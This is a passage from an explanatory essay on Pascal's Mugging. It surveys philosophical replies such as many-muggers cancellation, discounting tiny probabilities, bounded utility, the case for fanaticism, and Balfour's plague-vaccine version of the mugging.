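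Pascal first defends equal credences by suggesting that probabilities have a minimum, and that every scenario that breaks the laws of nature has it. The mugger objects that some of these scenarios are combinations of others and so must be less likely. The Stranger agrees, and argues instead that the remote possibilities on each side can be paired off. If Pascal gives up his wallet, it might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink, and if he keeps it, it might just as easily fly into his own sink. Some of these possibilities may objectively be more likely than others, but Pascal has no reason to give either side a greater total probability.

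Having no reason to favour one side doesn't give Pascal a reason to think that the two totals match exactly. He might equally conclude that he can't compare them, and then he couldn't use expected utility theory to decide. The Stranger also concedes that if the totals did differ, perhaps Pascal should take the offer.

The mugger's obvious reply is that he is standing there and has given his word. His word need not count for much to make paying worthwhile. If it makes a reward for paying 2 per cent more likely than a reward for refusing, and q is 10^−16, the difference is worth 2 Utils, while the wallet is worth only 1.

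Hiller and Hasan therefore argue in a footnote that his word should not raise Pascal's credence at all. They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, which gives

odds of powers after the mugging = odds before × P(mugging | powers) / P(mugging | no powers).

Someone who can grant quadrillions of happy days has little reason to want a stranger's wallet, so an Operator is much less likely than an ordinary person to make the mugger's offer. If an ordinary person is 1,000 times as likely to make it, Pascal's credence that the mugger has the powers he claims should fall from 10^−15 to about 10^−18.

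Hiller and Hasan's point about powers is reasonable, but Pascal gets his reward only if the man is an Operator who trades happy days for wallets, and such an Operator would be very likely to make this offer. Suppose Pascal's credence in powers of any kind starts at 10^−15 and his credence in a wallet-trading Operator starts at 10^−20. Suppose also that one ordinary stranger in 10,000 would make the offer, and that no other kind of Operator would. When the mugger makes it, Pascal's credence in the powers falls, as Hiller and Hasan predict, to a tenth of what it was. But his credence in a wallet-trading Operator rises 10,000-fold, and both are now about 10^−16. Bostrom's mugger also explains that he wants the money because livres are worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension.

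The mugger's offer may also raise the probability of other strange stories. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* suggested that the mugger might be an evil tempter, and saw no reason to think his claim favours his own story enough to matter. If he is a tempter testing Pascal, paying could be a disaster. But a promise to reward payment would normally be better evidence of someone who rewards payment than of someone who punishes it. The many-muggers reply shows that the dialogue's calculation is incomplete, because it sets the expected utility of refusing at zero without considering what else might follow from a refusal. The reply does not establish that the missing possibilities exactly cancel the mugger's offer, and unless they do, a larger promise can bring the problem back.

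### Planning for mistakes

Russell asks how well Pascal would judge the right credence in a dark alley, rather than what that credence ought to be. In his sequel, Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the wonderful deal he has just made. Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on people like him, and that he will lose his wallet again the next day. Pascal is pleased to hear this, and decides to choose a plan now and bind himself to it.

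Planning ahead changes nothing if Pascal will judge the evidence correctly. He already has a credence that a mugger with any given appearance is honest, and he should plan to accept if the promise is large enough at that credence. But Arnauld doubts that anyone can judge such small probabilities reliably. If the true probability is 10^−19 instead of 10^−16, an offer of 10^18 days has an expected value of 0.1 Utils instead of 100.

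They begin with a simple model. Half of all muggers look trustworthy enough to deserve a credence of 10^−16, and the other half deserve only 10^−20. Pascal can't tell them apart, and he is equally likely to guess "high" or "low" whichever kind he meets. His guess therefore carries no information, and the credence he should plan with is the average:

(10^−16 + 10^−20) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10^−17.

Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and promises just enough for the offer to look worth 1.5 Utils. If Pascal guesses high, the promise is 1.5 × 10^16 days, and its real expected utility is

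5 × 10^−17 × 1.5 × 10^16 ≈ 0.75,

which is less than the wallet is worth. If he guesses low, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10^20 days, and the offer is really worth about 7,500 Utils. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who strike him as more honest and pay the ones who strike him as less honest.

The advice is odd, but it follows from how the muggers set their offers. A mugger has to promise more when Pascal's estimate is lower, and in this model the estimate is not evidence of whether the mugger will pay. The shadier-looking mugger is no more trustworthy than the other, but he has promised 10,000 times as much.

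Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep the average as his credence. An offer that looks worth 1.5 Utils would then really be worth that much, and he should always accept. Arnauld replies that Pascal has some ability to judge people in real life, so he ought to adjust his credence somewhat, though he may adjust it by the wrong amount.

The model also protects Pascal only from muggers who offer little. A high guess is about twice what it should be, so an offer that looks worth 100 Utils is really worth 50, and he should still pay. More protection would require a stronger tendency to overestimate. Arnauld argues that such a tendency is realistic if errors are symmetrical in orders of magnitude, so that Pascal is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The average of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is 3.7 × 10^−15, well above the middle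 value. To represent this, Russell measures probabilities in log odds, a scale on which each step of one multiplies a small probability by about ten. On this model Pascal should lower his highest estimates and raise surprisingly low ones, so he should still be more willing to pay a mugger who looks unusually dishonest. This general pattern follows from the parameters stated in the paper, but the printed discount factors do not.

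Arnauld thinks the lesson is more useful in cases without a mugger. He imagines future philanthropists choosing between nets that prevent deadly fevers and a speculative project that would help far more people if it worked. Nobody is adjusting the promised benefits to exploit them, but they may still overestimate a very small chance of success. He thinks they should therefore plan to scale down the value they calculate for the project, unless their estimate of its chances is surprisingly low.

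Allowing for mistakes raises the reward a mugger must promise before Pascal should pay, but only by a finite factor. A mugger who knows that factor can multiply his promise by it, so some finite reward is still large enough. Arnauld admits that he had hoped for more.

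## Replies that change the decision rule, and the case for paying

None of these replies gives Pascal a dependable way to refuse while he maximizes expected utility and sets no limit on it. Other philosophers look for the fault in the decision rule itself, and they often use the dialogue as an example of fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson, whose *In Defense of Fanaticism* appeared in 2022, defines fanaticism precisely in *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*. He defines it as the view that for any finite sure good and any chance of winning, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

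Anyone who maximizes expected utility with unbounded utility is fanatical in this sense. Pascal can avoid fanaticism by ignoring some possibilities or by capping utility. Both options have drawbacks, and Wilkinson thinks they are serious enough to make fanaticism the better choice.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St Petersburg game, proposed counting very improbable cases as nothing. Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because those who maximize expected utility in the St Petersburg game or Pascal's mugging will probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Nicholas J. J. Smith had defended a weaker rule in 2014, under which people may ignore such probabilities but don't have to.

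In the simplest version, Pascal deletes every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then maximizes expected utility as usual. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) lists several proposed thresholds. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably differ.

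Pascal's credence of 10^−16 is below all three thresholds, so handing over his wallet becomes a certain loss of 1 Util. But a mugger who seemed six times as believable would pass Monton's threshold, and could then get the wallet by promising enough. Kosonen points out that the same problem arises wherever the threshold is. If utility is unbounded, a chance just above the threshold can outweigh any sure good, and taking that gamble seems no more sensible than taking one just below it.

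Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) shows that the verdict can also depend on how someone describes the outcomes. Suppose that 1 house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, half of them blue asbestos and half brown, and that the threshold for ignoring a risk is 1 in 15,000. Someone who drills into a wall has a 1-in-20,000 chance of releasing blue asbestos and the same chance of releasing brown. He may ignore both if he lists them separately, but if he lists them together, the chance is 1 in 10,000 and he has to count it. If he describes the dust in enough detail, every possible outcome falls below the threshold and he has no outcomes left to calculate with.

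Kosonen considers grouping outcomes that have the same utility, which would solve the asbestos problem, but grouping doesn't help when every outcome has a different utility. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine a prize of x years of happy life, where x is a random number between 0 and 1. Each exact length has probability zero, so Pascal would have to ignore them all.

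Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and uses the extreme ends only to break ties. Pascal can still refuse the mugger, because the promised reward is in the best 10^−16 of outcomes. But under this rule, helping 10^80 people with a probability just below the threshold is no better than helping one person with a probability just above it. Kosonen adds that someone who follows the rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

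Ignoring small probabilities can also make people too willing to take risks. Yoaav Isaacs made this objection in 2016, which Kaczmarek summarizes as saying that people who follow the rule will accept enormous dangers for tiny rewards if the dangers are improbable enough. Kosonen's example is a man who fires into the air above a crowd during a celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson argue in *Against the de minimis principle* (2020) that a threshold either leads people to ignore risks they should not ignore, such as someone's certain death, or requires more information than ordinary people have.

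### Ignoring outlandish possibilities

Kaczmarek wants to refuse the mugger without ignoring long shots in general. In his version of the mugging, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In a second case, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She asks for the same amount and says she will hand the medicine over if snow is falling on Los Angeles at daybreak a week later. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and take the warlord's bet, and he thinks many people would do the same.

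He stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. Since the man promises to save far more people, his chance of success must be far smaller. A threshold between the two chances would therefore separate the cases, but Kaczmarek's distinction does not depend on the odds. The chance that a fair coin will land heads 53 times in a row is about 10^−16, the same as Pascal's credence in the mugger. A successful spell would overturn people's view of how the world works, but that run of heads would not require them to revise it.

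Kaczmarek first considers letting people ignore any possibility that is far enough from their best understanding of the world, especially one that breaks the laws of nature. This goes wrong when they are unsure what the laws are. Suppose a woman divides her credence equally between two theories of quantum gravity. Switching on a device in her garage will destroy the world if one theory is true, but the device can't work if the other is. Averaged over the two theories, the disaster is about halfway to being outlandish, which might be far enough to ignore, yet switching on the device has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the world.

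He therefore calls an outcome outlandish only if the person has very little total credence in the models of the world that allow it. People may ignore such outcomes. This gives the right answer about the garage, but someone still has to choose a threshold for how little credence is little enough.

Kaczmarek also notes that if two magical bets are equally unlikely and one pays twice as much, a person may ignore the larger prize, count the smaller one and choose the worse bet. This problem disappears if people must always ignore outlandish outcomes, but he hesitates to require this because magic is still a genuine possibility.

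Martin Smith makes a similar proposal. His mugger claims he can order a nuclear strike that would kill billions of people. At a credence of one in a billion, keeping the wallet leads to several expected deaths. Smith measures risk by how abnormal an outcome would be, given the evidence, instead of by its probability. A death on a drive to the pharmacy would be abnormal, because something would have to go badly wrong, such as the brakes failing. Now suppose someone loads one chamber of one revolver among a vast number, picks a revolver at random and fires it at an innocent person. A death would not be abnormal, because the loaded chamber is as likely to come up as any other. Smith thinks nobody may ignore that possible death, however many revolvers there are, but a probability threshold would allow people to ignore it if there were enough revolvers.

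Kaczmarek thinks Smith would disagree with him about the warlord, presumably because snow in Los Angeles is abnormal but not outlandish. Lundgren and Stefánsson have also objected to this approach. Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and suggests ways to modify the approach.

### A ceiling on utility

Someone with bounded utility doesn't have to decide which possibilities to ignore. With a ceiling of 10^16 Utils or less, Pascal can turn down any offer that he thinks has a 10^−16 chance of being honored. This is a generous limit for one person, since 10^16 days is about 27 trillion years. It is much tighter as a limit on everyone's good, because eight billion people having only happy days would reach it in about 3,400 years.

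Kosonen explains that the standard axioms for expected utility require utility to be bounded, so a ceiling is orthodox in decision theory. The main objections are ethical. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10^10 years of happy life | One hour of misery |
| Second bet | 10^80 years of happy life | Two hours of misery |

If 10^10 years is already very close to the ceiling, the first bet is better, because avoiding one hour of misery matters more than gaining almost 10^80 happy years. A ceiling can also make the value of helping people depend on events nobody can affect. If enough good things had happened in other galaxies, lifting a billion people out of poverty would add almost no utility.

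Kosonen herself objects to combining a ceiling on utility with the view that more total well-being is always better. She shows that this combination can favour an option that is better for no one and worse for some. Suppose a billion people can each have 4 extra happy years for certain, or one coin toss can give all of them 10 extra years on heads and none on tails. The toss gives each person 5 extra years on average, so it is better for everyone if they value each year equally. But if total well-being stops adding utility at 4 billion years, the certain option reaches the ceiling, while the toss has only a 50 per cent chance of doing so. Maximizing expected utility then favours the certain option, even though it is worse for every person.

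This objection has less force for Pascal's own happy days. In the thread where Wilkinson introduced his paper, a commenter, apparently Wilkinson, wrote that it is "at least a little plausible" that people's utility is bounded when only their own good is at stake, but not at all plausible in morality. If that is right, a ceiling on utility could protect Pascal from the offer of a long life, but not from the mugger's appeal to the orphans.

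### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue that any theory of how to value gambles must have some unattractive feature of this kind. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and continues in this way. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with probability 0.999^50,000, which is less than 1 in 10^21, and he dies shortly afterwards.

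Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas identify three possible responses:

- A *reckless* theory accepts that the last ticket is better. Recklessness is their name for fanaticism.
- A *timid* theory rejects some trade, because at some point no increase in the prize can make up for even a slight fall in its probability.
- A *non-transitive* theory accepts that each ticket is better than the one before but denies that the last is better than the first.

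The ways of refusing the mugger are timid, but they stop the trades at very different points. If the man's utility has a ceiling of 10^16 happy days, and every day below it counts equally, he stops after 14 trades with a 98.6 per cent chance of collecting. If his utility is unbounded, Monton's threshold keeps him from being fanatical, but he still trades about 35,200 times, until his chance is close to 1 in 2 quadrillion and he will almost certainly die. He then refuses to give up another 0.1 per cent of that chance for ten times the prize.

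Recklessness has its own problems. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than any given sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be at least as good. A reckless person therefore prefers any chance of infinite happiness, however small, to any finite good, which brings back Pascal's Wager. Beckstead and Thomas also show that a reckless person must sometimes value a gamble above every prize it could yield, as happens in the St Petersburg game. They do not settle on any of the three responses, though they are not inclined to give up transitivity.

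### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson's main example, Dyson's Wager, replaces the mugger with a choice between two uses for $2,000. A donor can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research on a form of matter that might support blissful minds in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of producing arbitrarily many happy lives. Wilkinson admits his own intuition favours the bednets, but he argues that people who reject fanaticism must make other judgments that look deeply irrational.

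Kosonen sets out an argument very similar to one of his, which is easiest to follow with moderate numbers. Suppose you can create one happy life for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of creating 11. A distant planet that you can't affect has a 10 per cent chance of having no happy lives and a 9 per cent chance of having each number from 1 to 10. Your gamble succeeds exactly when the distant planet has none. The table shows the chance of each total number of happy lives.

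| Total happy lives | If you create one for certain | If you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble moves 1 per cent of the probability from the worst total to the best and leaves the rest unchanged, so it gives the better overall prospect. If events on the distant planet shouldn't affect your choice, the gamble must also be better on its own. The same construction works with a 10^−16 chance of success if the gamble would create more than 10^16 lives. This is the same threshold above which the gamble has the higher expected value, although the argument doesn't rely on the premise that anyone should maximize expected value.

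But the principle about distant events causes a problem in gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Kosonen presents a proof by Russell that compares two pairs of St Petersburg games. Each pair has one game here and one far away. In the first pair, each game creates 2^n happy lives, where n is the number of coin flips. In the second pair, each game creates one life fewer. Each game in the first pair is better than its counterpart, so by the principle the first pair should be better too. Yet Russell links the coin flips so that both pairs always create the same total number of lives. A defender of fanaticism could apply the principle only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but would need a reason for the restriction.

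Kosonen also wrote *Pascal's Hell*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. In it, fanaticism leads to something much worse than the loss of a wallet. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a coin. Tails gives everyone on Earth fifty years of agony, and heads creates a thousand googolplex happy planets. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts, so humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. Repeating the bet doesn't help him, since always refusing would almost certainly turn out better.

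Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism may not commit him to paying the mugger. The reply in his thread accepts Pascal's Wager in the moral case but suggests that the mugging "seems avoidable", because it requires someone acting strategically to exploit the victim. A richer decision rule for dealing with such people might protect Pascal, but the reply does not specify one.

### A mugging without magic

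In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour removes the magic from the mugger's story. A mugger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The mugger says the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and needs £2 more to pay its electricity bill and finish the only vaccine that would work, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the mugger a pint.

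Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion. If that part is true, he gives the rest of the story one in a million, so his credence in the whole story is 10^−9 × 10^−6 = 10^−15. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at any time, about 10^16 people could still live on it. The pint therefore saves

10^−15 × 10^16 = 10 lives

in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will probably die out later anyway, and puts the chance of that at 99 per cent. The mugger divides by 100, which leaves 0.1 lives. At 20,000 days per life, that is 2,000 days, although the mugger mistakenly says 200. The division is also generous to Pascal, because it ignores everyone who would live before the later extinction. He buys the pint.

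The arguments for refusing Bostrom's mugger work less well here. Pascal's credence of 10^−15 is twice Monton's threshold, so he would need a higher threshold to ignore the story. Kaczmarek expects that a mugger who keeps raising the reward will eventually have to claim something fantastic, but this mugger's reward depends only on ordinary estimates of how long humanity could last. The conspiracy is far-fetched but breaks no law of nature, so it is less clear that Pascal may dismiss it as outlandish.

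Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, raises a related difficulty about real efforts to prevent extinction. Humanity's chance of survival is not close to 0 or 1, and a donation changes it only slightly. That slight change is the difference between two middling probabilities, so discounting the tails doesn't remove it. Tarsney shows that bounded utility and tail discounting can be as fanatical as expected value in such cases. He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should not require a preference for the sure good over the long shot, and should allow a person to have no settled preference between them.

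Balfour's mugger then warns Pascal that the future of humanity will mug him every waking moment, because everything he does might slightly change the risk of extinction. Driving to one shop takes him past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that he can invent a story about the other shop too, since its bright orange branding might make some future leader more irritable. He suggests treating the risks as equal and choosing the shop he prefers. The mugger replies that being able to tell a story about each shop doesn't make the stories equally plausible, and that the smallest difference in probability is enough to decide the choice.

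Hiller and Hasan agree with Pascal on this point, since under their many-muggers reply he can set aside remote possibilities when he has no reason to think either side outweighs the other. Beckstead and Thomas suggest something similar about infinite payoffs. A person choosing between cake and ice cream might reasonably give both the same tiny chance of leading to an infinite payoff.

As in the alley, though, the two sides no longer cancel if Pascal has even a slight idea which side is more dangerous. With 10^16 lives at stake, a difference of 5 × 10^−21 in the probability of extinction is worth one happy day. Cancelling is also harder to justify in the pub than on the road, because the mugger has told Pascal that buying the pint will save humanity, but nobody has told him that refusing will.
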